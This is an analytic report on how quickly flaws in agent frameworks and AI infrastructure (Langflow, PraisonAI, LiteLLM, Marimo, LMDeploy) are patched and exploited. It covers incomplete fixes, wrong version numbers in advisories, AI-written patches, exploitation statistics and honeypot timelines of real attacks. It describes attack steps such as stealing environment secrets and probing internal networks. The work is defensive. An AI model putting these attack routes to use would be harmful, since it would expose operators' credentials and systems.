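Federal agencies had until 8 April to act. Version 1.9.0 was released on 14 April, six days after that deadline, according to Penligent, a security vendor that cites PyPI. CISA's instructions covered this case by telling agencies to stop using the product if no mitigation was available. The time to fix this flaw was 13 days if measured to when the correction entered the public code, and 48 days if measured to a stable release that operators could install.

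The maintainers confirmed JFrog's finding and quickly corrected the affected versions in GitHub's database. Other databases caught up unevenly:

- GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) listed everything up to 1.8.2 as affected from 26 March. On 17 May, a month after the release of 1.9.0, the page still told readers that no solution was available.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), last changed on 10 April, gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version in its description but labels a link to the 1.8.2 release as a fix.
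- NVD added 1.8.2 to its list of affected versions at some point. A copy of the record kept by Wazuh, a maker of security monitoring software, and updated on 22 May, still had one field with only versions below 1.8.2 as affected and another with everything below 1.9.0.

A scanning tool that relied on the outdated field would have raised no alert for 1.8.2.

Sources also disagree about which test builds contain the fix. The Hacker News reported that 1.9.0.dev8 did, whereas NVD lists builds up to 1.9.0.dev11 as vulnerable. JFrog's successful test of the later dev18 build doesn't settle which is right.

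Langflow 1.9.0 also repaired an earlier patch for a different flaw. That patch checked file names in incoming requests to stop users from saving uploads outside the proper folder. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-33309* (2026), one kind of upload bypassed this check, and the code that writes the files had no check of its own. Anyone with an account could use the gap to take over the server. Tenable lists versions 1.2.0 to 1.8.1 as vulnerable and 1.9.0 as fixed, which again leaves the status of 1.8.2 unclear.

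### Testing the second route

People usually check a patch by repeating the reported attack to see whether it still works. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) set out to show that software can pass this check and still be vulnerable.

Garware's test has three parts. It repeats the original attack with a harmless action, such as creating a marker file, in place of the damage. It then attempts the same forbidden action by a second route, which Garware found by reading the source code. Finally, as a positive control, it checks that the software carries out a similar, permitted action. If the control fails, the result is "inconclusive". Without that rule, a broken test or a program that refused every request would look like a successful patch. Garware ran the test under fourteen conditions, most of them deliberate faults, and it never classified a broken run as a working fix.

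The agent framework PraisonAI can load extra tools from a Python file in its working folder. Loading the file runs its code, so an attacker who controls the file can take control of the program. To fix this flaw, CVE-2026-40287, the maintainers turned the feature off unless an operator enables it. They added a check for this setting in two places but missed a third, which loads tools for templates.

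| PraisonAI version | Reported route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | open | open |
| 4.6.31 | blocked | open |
| 4.6.32 | blocked | blocked |

A tester who only repeated the original attack would have approved 4.6.31. The second route later received its own CVE, CVE-2026-44334, and an advisory that describes it as a bypass of the earlier patch. Garware was therefore reproducing a documented failure, which makes it a good test of the method.

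The advisories also list the wrong version number for the first fix. They give it as 4.5.139, but Garware opened the packages on PyPI and found the check only from 4.5.140 onwards. An operator who installed 4.5.139 would still have had both routes open.

Garware planted the file and called PraisonAI's loading functions directly. This shows what the software does with a malicious file, but not how an attacker would get one there over a network. Nobody else has repeated the experiment. PraisonAI had the same weakness in another place, which Garware left alone because it was publicly known and unpatched at the time of writing.

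A flaw in CrewAI, another agent framework, shows how a wrong version number can arise without any mistake by the maintainers. CVE-2026-37007 let a caller write files outside the intended folder. The official record links to the correction in the code but names no fixed version. Other databases give a guess, listing 1.10.2rc1, a release candidate, as the last affected version, which would make every later version safe. Garware tested 1.11.0, a later stable release, and could still write outside the folder, but 1.11.1 blocked the attempt. Garware did not test every trial build, so an earlier one may also contain the fix.

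The experiment covered four more flaws, three in the framework Langroid and one in Agno. In each case the attack worked on the older version but not on the newer one. However, for these flaws and for CrewAI's, Garware tried only variations on the reported route, not a separate one, so the tests could have missed a gap like PraisonAI's.

Garware also dropped a LlamaIndex flaw from the study. The function named in the advisory was identical before and after the supposed fix, but the developers could have corrected the flaw elsewhere in the program. Garware chose the cases by hand and states that the study does not estimate how common incomplete fixes are.

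### What the failure rates count

Researchers who estimate how often fixes fail usually look for second patches, because if maintainers had to correct the same flaw twice, the first fix may have failed. This method only finds failures that someone noticed.

The best-known estimate comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), which found that about 7 per cent of the fixes it studied were incomplete. The study collected 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 flaws in 682 open-source projects. Li and Paxson found 682 flaws with more than one code change and set aside 242 whose changes all came within a day, assuming the developers had split up their work. They read a random sample of 50 from the remaining 440, and the first fix was incomplete in 26 of them. Applying that share to all 440 gives about 229 flaws, or 7 per cent of the 3,094.

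With a sample of 50, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 9 per cent, allowing for sampling error alone. Li and Paxson think their estimate is more likely too low than too high, because some recent patches had not had time to fail and because they could link a second patch to a flaw only if NVD listed it or the developers mentioned the CVE number or the first patch in their notes. Incomplete fixes in the sample took a median of 181.5 days to complete. Li and Paxson also estimated that about 5 per cent of fixes introduced new errors.

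In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) reached a similar figure with an automated search. Of 8,100 patches, 476 (5.9 per cent) had a later patch that completed them. The researchers confirmed that 239 of the 476 incomplete patches could have left or caused a security problem, so the share of dangerous failures may be nearer 3 per cent. For 84.6 per cent of the 476, the public reports didn't mention that a second patch was necessary, so an operator who applied only the listed patch would have had no reason to look for another.

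That silence probably explains why the largest study has the lowest rate. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, examined 25,113 flaws with open-source patches and found 641 incomplete fixes, or 2.6 per cent. They counted only patches linked from NVD's records, which analysts seldom update after publication, so slow repairs, which leave users exposed for longest, are the most likely to be missing. Of the 518 incomplete fixes with known dates, developers had completed 336 within a day.

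Qi and colleagues also tested whether existing tools could spot an incomplete patch in advance. They trained seven models that detect vulnerable code and measured how well each distinguished partly fixed code from fully fixed code. All seven were right less than half the time. The models often produced the same result for the original code, the partial fix and the final version, because a patch changes only a few lines.

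The closest figure for software built around language models is a failure rate of 8 per cent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain*, studied 529 flaws reported in 75 projects between January 2023 and October 2024. Only 300 had a fix available, and 24 of those fixes were ineffective, which led to 34 further vulnerabilities. In one case, LlamaIndex's developers tried to make AI-generated code safe by rejecting certain patterns, but a later report showed that an attacker could do the same damage without using those patterns.

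This 8 per cent can't be compared directly with Li and Paxson's 7 per cent to judge whether AI projects patch as well as others, because the two studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues looked for new vulnerabilities that arose from old fixes, while Li and Paxson looked for repeated changes under a single CVE number. The 75 projects include training tools and databases as well as agent software, and the data stop before either of the Langflow flaws described above. Fixes from late 2024 also had hardly any time to fail before the data ended.

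In Shen and colleagues' study, 27 per cent of flaws stayed exploitable after developers acted. Some of those developers had only added a warning, so the figure is not a rate of failed patches.

None of these studies measures how often an advisory names the wrong version. Langflow 1.8.2 would not appear in any of them as a failed fix, because the fix worked but was missing from the release.

### Patches written by AI

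Maintainers with more reports than they can handle may ask a language model to write the patches. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a large test of this by the password-manager company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches for each of six recent flaws, 6,480 in all. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the real fix, and sorted the other 6,080 by result:

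| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and left the program's behaviour intact | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67 per cent. They varied the information that the models received, and some of the instructions deliberately gave the wrong cause or the wrong kind of repair. The success rate rose to 31 per cent when the models received only accurate information and fell to 15 per cent when they received wrong information. Inaccurate reports therefore explain some of the failures, but most attempts failed even with accurate ones.

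Even the patches that closed the flaw were often fragile. More than a third of them blocked the path to the dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. Like Langflow's first fix, these patches fail if someone finds another path to it. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, where a component evaluated text from users as if it were code. Both models often wrote patches to neutralise particular characters in the text, but the sound repair was to switch to a restricted evaluator.

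The 26 per cent describes first drafts that no maintainer had reviewed, so it is not a failure rate for published patches and is not directly comparable to Li and Paxson's 7 per cent, which describes changes that projects had accepted. The test also used only six flaws, and success varied widely among them. 1Password picked recent flaws because the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training, and a complete repair of each one meant changing several parts of the program. After publication, critics told the company that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back, and newer models may do better.

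Each attempt cost two to three dollars to generate and run through automated checks, not counting the work of confirming that the patch closes every route of attack and breaks nothing else. Anthropic told 1Password that models now produce patches faster than people can verify them, and recommended testing patches by running them as well as reading them, with experts doing the final review.

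## Across all software, how often are disclosed flaws exploited, and is it happening sooner?

A late or faulty fix does harm only if someone attacks the flaw, and as far as anyone knows, attackers ignore most flaws. Estimates of the share they exploit range from about 0.3 to 4 per cent, depending on what counts as an attack. It is less clear whether attacks now come sooner after a flaw becomes public, because three recent measurements give different answers, mostly due to differences in how the researchers count.

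### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers the 495 flaws that the company added to its KEV catalogue between January and June. That equals 1.4 per cent of the number of CVE records published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023. The ratio fell because CVE records grew faster than newly exploited flaws. Compared with the previous six months, the number of records rose by 45 per cent and the number of newly exploited flaws by 10 per cent.

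The 1.4 per cent is not the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw, because many of the 495 are old and attackers will probably use more of the flaws published in 2026. Of the 495, 148 had been public for more than a year before the first known attack.

A proper rate requires following a fixed group of flaws over time. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) does this with CISA's smaller catalogue. Its counts imply that within 210 days CISA had listed 132 (0.34 per cent) of the 38,460 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, leaving out withdrawn records. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, the figure is 44 of 15,174 (0.29 per cent).

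CISA's catalogue is small partly because the agency is strict about evidence. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) suggests that CISA probably relies on a restricted set of trusted sources, so a listing is very likely to be right but the catalogue leaves out some reported attacks. VulnCheck draws on more sources. Seventy-nine organisations were the first to report an attack on at least one of the 495 flaws in its half-year count, and CISA was first for only 19 of those flaws. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), VulnCheck's catalogue held 4,599 flaws and CISA's held 1,513.

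The highest estimate comes from the data behind EPSS, a scoring system that predicts exploitation. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) cites evidence that attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws every month. This count includes old flaws that attackers use month after month, whereas the two catalogues add each flaw only once.

| What counts as exploited | Flaws | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
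| Listed by CISA within 210 days of publication | 132 | 0.3% of flaws published from mid-March to December 2025 | Martinuz and Ceravolo |
| Added to VulnCheck's catalogue in the first half of 2026 | 495 | 1.4% of the number of records published in that half-year | VulnCheck |
| Any known exploitation in a given month | about 12,000 | roughly 4% of all flaws ever published | Jacobs |

Attackers often use these few flaws. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the break-ins that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Among the cases where Mandiant identified how the attacker got in, 32 per cent began with an exploited flaw, more than with any other method.

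An increase in known exploitation can also come from better record-keeping. Of the 495 flaws, 28 were in AI products and a third were in software for running websites, many of them in WordPress plugins. VulnCheck observes that the number of exploited flaws jumped in 2024, around the time three WordPress security companies began issuing many more CVE numbers. Attackers may have been exploiting such flaws all along, but flaws without CVE numbers were much harder to count.

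Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found the steepest rise in these reports. The number of newly disclosed flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more that were confirmed as exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. But Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* lists only seven for 2022. That is so low that, here too, some of the growth since then probably reflects better detection or a change in what the company counts.

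### Three measurements of speed

VulnCheck measures the time from the publication of a CVE record to the earliest evidence of an attack. The median was 120 days for flaws added to its list in 2025 and 80 days for those added in the first half of 2026, which suggests that attackers are getting faster. But the share of flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent over the same period.

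Mandiant measures the mean time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation. That mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, and Mandiant estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation came a week before the patch on average. Lbath and colleagues quote the same series, but they apply the 63 days to 2018 and 2019 together and add a figure of five days for 2023. Most of the fall therefore happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

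Lbath and colleagues did their own measurement of the time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing in CISA's catalogue, and found no trend. The median was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed between 24 and 30 per cent of the flaws on or before the day of the record, also with no trend.

The LiteLLM flaw of April 2026 would be measured at about plus eight days by Mandiant's method and minus 12 by VulnCheck's. Lbath and colleagues' method would give zero, because CISA listed the flaw on the day its CVE record appeared.

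### Why the averages disagree

The choice of average matters as much as the choice of clock. Suppose attackers first used five flaws 10 days before publication, on the day itself, and 2, 5 and 400 days afterwards. Counting the first lag as -10 days, the mean is 79.4 days and the median is 2. The table shows how the figures change when a researcher treats the same five attacks differently.

| Treatment | Mean (days) | Median (days) | Share attacked by day zero |
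|---|---|---|---|
| All five attacks | 79.4 | 2 | 40% |
| Leaving out the attack after 400 days | -0.75 | 1 | 50% |
| Leaving out the attack 10 days before publication | 101.75 | 3.5 | 25% |
| Starting the clock three days later | 76.4 | -1 | 60% |

Removing one late attack lowers the mean by 80 days but barely changes the median. Starting the count three days later has little effect on the mean but makes the median negative. A reader who treated the first two rows as two different years would conclude that attackers had become much faster.

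Mandiant's minus seven days is a mean, so a few very early attacks could produce it. If attackers used four flaws two days after the patch and a fifth 43 days before it, the mean would be minus seven, even though four of the five attacks came after the patch. Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, wrote in the post announcing *M-Trends 2026* that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released", but the mean alone can't establish that.

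Other data from Google do support the claim for the flaws that Mandiant tracks. The forum post *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) summarises an earlier Mandiant study of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, of which 97 (70 per cent) were zero-days. The mean time-to-exploit for that year was still plus five days. If that mean included the zero-days, a minority of late attacks must have raised it above zero.

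The number of zero-days has not risen steeply since then. GTIG, Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 in 2025 and says the yearly total has been between 60 and 100 over the past five years. The fall in the mean may therefore be partly due to fewer late attacks, or to attackers using some zero-days for longer before anyone noticed.

Mandiant's sample also differs from the others. It covers flaws that Mandiant knows attackers have used, many of them in break-ins at large organisations, where well-funded groups use zero-days. VulnCheck's list includes many flaws in WordPress plugins. Both firms' figures can be accurate for the flaws they track. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* found that over 80 per cent of the known exploited flaws it tracked over four years were not zero-days.

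Patching can still prevent attacks even when the average is negative. One of the flaws that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 was in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software. At least four groups had probably used the flaw before SAP released a patch in April. Six more began using it afterward, and operators who installed the patch promptly could have kept those six out.

### Late attacks and unfinished years

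Lbath and colleagues included only CVE records that were at least 104 days old, and counted a flaw as exploited only if CISA listed it within 90 days of its CVE record. This gives every flaw the same amount of time to qualify, whichever year it comes from, but it leaves out flaws that CISA lists later, such as the Ray flaw that became public in November 2025 and was listed the following August.

Without such a rule, exploitation will seem faster in recent years even if attackers have not changed. By the end of 2025, a flaw published in 2020 could have been first attacked more than five years after publication, while any first attack on a flaw published in January 2025 must have come within a year. Later first attacks on 2025 flaws haven't happened yet, so they can't raise that year's average delay.

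This may explain much of the most dramatic decline in print. Flashpoint reports these averages for the time between disclosure and first known exploitation:

| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to exploit (days) | 745 | 518 | 405 | 296 | 115 | 44 |

Flashpoint calls this a collapse, but if the years are those in which the flaws became public, the average would have fallen steeply even if attackers had kept a constant pace. A fair comparison would count, for every year, only the attacks that came within, say, 90 days of a flaw's disclosure.

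Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the CISA catalogue fell from 8.5 to 5 days, and the mean from 61 to 28.5 days. Lbath and colleagues found no decline in the same catalogue. The large gap between Rapid7's mean and median shows that it kept at least some of the late listings that the 90-day rule removes. If Rapid7 also grouped flaws by year of publication, there was less time for late listings to appear in the newer group.

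The flat result has its own weakness, because CISA's catalogue records when the agency listed a flaw, not when the first attack happened. The median is also only two to five days, so it has little room to fall. If attackers began exploiting flaws in the first hour instead of on the second day, but CISA still needed a few days to confirm each case, the median would hardly change. Lbath and colleagues' data are therefore better at ruling out a large slowdown in known attacks than a speed-up of a day or two.

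### What changed in VulnCheck's median

VulnCheck also published the counts behind its medians, so readers can trace the source of the drop from 120 to 80 days. The 2025 counts total 884 flaws.

| First known attack | Added in 2025 | Added in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

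In both periods, attackers had used about 38 per cent of the flaws within a month of publication. In the later period, they used a smaller share of these on the day of publication and a larger share in the following weeks. The median time to exploitation fell because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller part of the list.

The median age of exploited flaws may have fallen because attackers lost interest in old flaws, or because the number of new records surged. When far more flaws are new, attackers who choose targets the same way as before will exploit more new ones, which lowers the median.

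The number of flaws exploited soon after publication has hardly changed either. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws known to have been exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, apparently for the same half of each year. The 2026 count was about 0.6 per cent of newly published flaws, a smaller share than before because many more flaws were published.

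Attackers were quickest to exploit flaws in security tools, developer tools, desktop applications and the systems companies use to manage their devices. VulnCheck attributes this to how widely organisations install such software and how much access it has.

### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Few flaws are ever attacked, so operators need a way to choose which to fix first. Severity scores don't narrow the list enough. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean fixing over half of all published flaws.

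EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes new scores every day. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the model's inputs: the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, mentions online and any public exploit code. FIRST does not release the model or its data. The score does not account for how a particular organisation uses the software or how much damage an attack would do there.

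Version 5 of the model came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, whose team builds the model, used data from 4 May to test how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025. Version 5 scored 0.633, 23 per cent higher than version 4's 0.514. These scores measure the quality of the ranking, not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

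The model covers more than 318,000 flaws. Most are years old, so attackers have had time to show which ones they use. New flaws are harder to score because there may be no exploit code, discussion or recorded attack to learn from.

Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4 on new flaws, assuming a security team that could examine only 5 per cent of them. They reconstructed each flaw's score as it stood 30 days after publication, then counted how many flaws on the team's list CISA added to its catalogue over the next 180 days.

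| Flaws published | Later listed by CISA | In the top 5% by EPSS | In the top 5% by CVSS | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

EPSS did clearly better in 2025. CVSS was at a disadvantage because 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 places on its list of 1,919. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the flaws published first, but even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS total only to nine. In early 2026 the numbers were too small to show which system was better, and a different choice of tied flaws could have put the other system ahead.

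Both systems missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed. Even the more successful EPSS list of 2025 contained about 120 flaws for every one that CISA later added. The test did not cover version 5, which came out after the last scores it used.

Scores can also rise too late to be useful. One flaw in the test, CVE-2025-68613, had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 after 30 days. CISA didn't list it until 11 March 2026, so the higher score came in time. But a team that waited 30 days for better scores would have waited too long for 92 of the 132 flaws from 2025 that CISA listed within 210 days. CISA had listed 70 of those 92 by the end of the first week.

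*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* points out that EPSS also gives no score to a flaw without a published CVE record. This matters particularly for agent software. The LiteLLM flaw had no such record at the time of the first known attack, so it could not have had a score. The fifth of AI advisories that Costa found without a CVE number would not have had a score either.

### Two readings of the flat trend

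Lbath and colleagues found no change in their measure of the time to attack, although many people in the security industry expected attacks to come faster once AI systems could find flaws and write working exploits. Researchers are reporting far more flaws, and Lbath and colleagues found that the share rated high or critical rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026. They suggest that defenders may be handling the extra flaws without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or may be using it in ways that the catalogues do not capture.

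VulnCheck argues that AI tools are currently more likely to help defenders strengthen their software than to help attackers find flaws first. It found known attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 per cent, close to its general ratio of 1.4 per cent. It also found that only 126 of the 23,019 findings Anthropic had reported from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, had become CVE records, and that attackers had used one of those.

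These comparisons are weaker than they look. The general ratio includes attacks on flaws that are many years old, while most of the AI-found flaws are recent and attackers have had little time to exploit them. Compared with other flaws of the same age, 1.3 per cent might look high, but 14 cases are too few to be sure. The Glasswing total is weak evidence about attackers' behaviour, because attackers would have to find the unpublished flaws themselves.

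A steady number of attacks also doesn't prove that defenders are keeping up. If a few flaws in widely used products already get attackers into most of the places they want to reach, thousands more in obscure software will make little difference to them. A fix also doesn't protect a system until its operator installs it.

The argument that hidden attacks are happening starts with what AI models can already do. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. In another test, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only the information available at the time of each release. Investigators have also confirmed that real attackers use AI agents, though nobody has measured the share of break-ins that involve them. Mandiant did not consider breaches in 2025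 to be the direct result of AI.

Lbath and colleagues found that public exploit code first appeared a median of five days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. This delay is only weak evidence against attackers building exploits faster, because criminals have little reason to publish an exploit they have built for themselves.

The catalogues certainly miss some attacks. VulnCheck's honeypots recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws in its half-year count, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. Careful attackers are even harder to detect. Kutscher describes intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM to stay in networks for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover such an intruder they can no longer tell how it got in. The flaw may then never enter a catalogue, or may enter it with a date far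 too late.

The available figures on attacks also stop too early to settle the matter. The monthly number of new CVE records nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October, according to Lbath and colleagues. Their figures on attacks cover records published up to mid-July, VulnCheck's end in June and Mandiant's in 2025, so none of the three includes flaws published in the busiest months.

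## How soon are flaws in agent software attacked?

The general catalogues list too few AI products to give a reliable average time to attack. Most of the available figures come from honeypots run by Sysdig, the cloud security company that recorded the first known attack on LiteLLM. In five cases between March and May 2026, attackers first tried to exploit the flaw between 3 hours 44 minutes and 36 hours after GitHub's Advisory Database listed it.

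The five cases show how fast attackers can be but are a poor guide to their usual speed, because the reports cover only flaws that someone attacked.

### How Sysdig times an attack

When a serious advisory appears, Sysdig's researchers install the vulnerable version on honeypots at several cloud providers and record the traffic. They measure the time from the advisory's entry into GitHub's central database to the first request aimed at the flaw.

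According to Sysdig's report on Langflow, the researchers set up their Langflow honeypots within hours of the advisory. They did the same for Marimo, a notebook program data scientists use to write and run Python code. Machines that go online after an advisory cannot record earlier attacks, so this method never produces a negative time to exploit. The delay Sysdig measured also includes the time an attacker needs to find a new honeypot.

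The date from which the time to attack is counted matters as much here as it did for LiteLLM. An attacker who watches the projects' own advisory pages can learn of a flaw before Sysdig starts counting. For a flaw in the model server LMDeploy, the gap was three days, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting praisonai package* (2026) dates the disclosure of the PraisonAI flaw to 8 May, also three days before Sysdig's count begins.

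| Software | Delay from GitHub's database entry | Delay from the earliest known notice | What the first known attackers did | Fixed version when the database listed the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | 3 h 44 min | about 3 days | confirmed the flaw and left | apparently none |
| Marimo, CVE-2026-39987 | 9 h 41 min | no earlier notice known | copied planted passwords | 0.23.0, available by the next day |
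| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 12 h 31 min | 3 days 12 h | searched the network behind the server | 0.12.3, available by the next day |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 20 h | about 2 days | tested the flaw; secrets copied within 25 h | none for another four weeks |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 36 h 7 min | 5 days 7 h | queried the tables of stored keys | 1.83.7, out for six days |

None of the four flaws with a second date was attacked within a day of the earliest notice. Measured from that notice, the Langflow flaw was attacked soonest of the four, instead of the PraisonAI flaw. As with LiteLLM, neither column shows how long the attackers needed to prepare.

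Sysdig found no public exploit code for the Marimo, LMDeploy or Langflow flaws at the time of the first exploitation attempts. The advisories contained enough detail for attackers to exploit the flaws without it. Attacking Marimo took hardly any skill, because the program gave a command line to anyone who connected to an address listed in the advisory.

Attackers may be using AI to turn advisories into working attacks, as Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) infers from the speed of this attack, but the case is weak evidence for it. A person could have exploited this flaw within minutes of reading the advisory, and Sysdig judged that the intruder explored the machine by hand. The intruder connected four times over about 90 minutes, mistyped a command and looked through the folders one at a time. In the third session, they copied a file of fake cloud keys that Sysdig had planted.

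The LMDeploy attacker was more systematic. LMDeploy can fetch an image from a user-supplied web address, and vulnerable versions did not check whether the address belonged to the operator's internal network. In ten requests over eight minutes, the attacker used this feature to look for cloud credentials and databases behind the server, and also tried a command that can cut the connection between machines running a model together.

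### Langflow from first scan to stolen secrets

The Langflow advisory entered GitHub's database on 17 March at 20:05 UTC. It identified the vulnerable function and explained how an outsider could get code into it. At 16:04 the next day, a visitor made one of the honeypots run a harmless command and send the result to an outside server, which is enough to prove that a machine will run a stranger's code.

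Three more internet addresses sent the same test over the next 35 minutes. The requests carried the name of nuclei, a popular scanning tool that runs tests its users write. Nuclei's public collection had no test for this flaw, so someone must have written one privately.

Attackers using their own scripts appeared between 21 and 24 hours after the advisory. One of them listed the machine's folders and user accounts, then tried to download a second program from a server that was already set up. Sysdig interprets this as the work of someone who had a set of tools ready and only had to add a way to break in.

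At 20:55, just under 25 hours after the advisory and five hours after the first test, an attacker copied the environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. On a typical Langflow server, they include database passwords and keys for model providers and cloud accounts. The attacker then searched for database and settings files and read the ones that contained secrets.

In the first 48 hours, the honeypots recorded attacks from six addresses, but there may have been only two attackers. The four scanning addresses sent identical code, which suggests one operator. The other two sent their data to the same server, which also suggests one operator, although they could have been two people using the same toolkit.

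Attackers had only run a test at 20 hours, the point by which the report's title says they had "compromised Langflow AI pipelines". The theft came five hours later, on machines that Sysdig had set up to be attacked. CISA's listing of the flaw a week later confirmed that real organisations were also at risk.

The attackers may also have had more than 20 hours to prepare, because the fix and the project's own advisory were public before 17 March. Operators had to wait until 27 days after the first attempt for a stable release with a working fix. Sysdig told them to update immediately or, if they had no patched version, to block access to the vulnerable function. Only blocking access would have helped users of the stable releases.

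### The scanner that found PraisonAI

PraisonAI's flaw was in an older server component that came with its login switched off. According to *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026), anyone who could reach the server could list its agents and start the workflow the operator had set up. They could not tell the agents what to do, because the server ignored the text of the request and ran the workflow as configured.

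The possible damage therefore depends on what the workflow does. If it only summarises documents, an attacker could run it thousands of times and make the operator pay for the model usage. If its agents can write files or send messages, each run may also trigger those actions.

The advisory entered GitHub's database on 11 May at 13:56 UTC. At 17:32, a scanner identifying itself as CVE-Detector sent one of Sysdig's machines about 70 requests in 50 seconds, looking for common mistakes such as exposed password files. Eight minutes later it sent about 70 more, aimed at agent software and Model Context Protocol servers. One of these requested PraisonAI's list of agents, and the machine returned it without requiring a login.

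The scanner requested the list once more and then stopped. It had confirmed the weakness but never sent the request that starts the workflow, so no agent or tool ran. Clark thinks the scanner was compiling a list of vulnerable machines to attack later with other tools, which is a common practice. Clark's report, published the next day, describes no return visit.

The shortest of the five figures measures the time to a probe. Sysdig applied a stricter test to Marimo, measuring the time until an attacker opened a command line. In the first 12 hours, 125 other addresses scanned the Marimo honeypots, but Sysdig did not count those scans as exploitation. By that standard, PraisonAI had no recorded exploitation when Clark published.

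The advisory may not have prompted the probe. Only two of the roughly 140 requests went to the page that matched the flaw, and a general scanner for agent software might already have been requesting that page. The scanner did check for PraisonAI's version number, so its author knew the product. A record of its visits before 11 May could show whether it began requesting the page only after the advisory came out, but Clark doesn't provide one.

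Operators probably had no fixed version to install that afternoon. Clark writes that the newest release on PyPI "at the time of publication" was 4.6.33, which was vulnerable. Publication could mean the advisory on 11 May or Clark's own report on 12 May, but either way the fixed version, 4.6.34, was not on PyPI when the advisory appeared. In an entry dated 11 May, Snyk tells users to upgrade to 4.6.34, though it may have added that advice later.

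Alternatively, operators could move to PraisonAI's newer server component, as Clark advised. It accepts connections only from its own machine unless an operator changes the setting. PraisonAI's logs are little help in finding out whether someone has already used the flaw, because requests from strangers look the same as legitimate ones.

### AI products in the catalogues

Honeypots record attempts on machines that nobody relies on, while the KEV catalogues draw on more kinds of evidence, including investigations of real break-ins. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue in the first half of 2026, of which 28 were AI flaws. These 28 cover most layers of agent software, including frameworks such as Langflow and PraisonAI, workflow tools such as n8n and Flowise, model servers such as Ollama, and the LiteLLM gateway. Fewer than 28 are in agent software itself, because the count includes flaws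 in more general products such as Budibase, a tool for building business applications.

On its own canaries, VulnCheck saw attacks on 10 of the 28 AI flaws (36 per cent) and 51 of the other 467 flaws in the half-year count (11 per cent). The difference could mean that attackers scan the whole internet for AI products more often, but it could equally mean that VulnCheck runs more canaries for AI products than for, say, obscure WordPress plugins.

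The canaries also recorded attackers using two Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, to steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners, and try to reach other machines on the network. VulnCheck thinks the credentials were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. CISA had listed neither flaw when the report came out, so an operator who patched only what CISA listed would have left both open.

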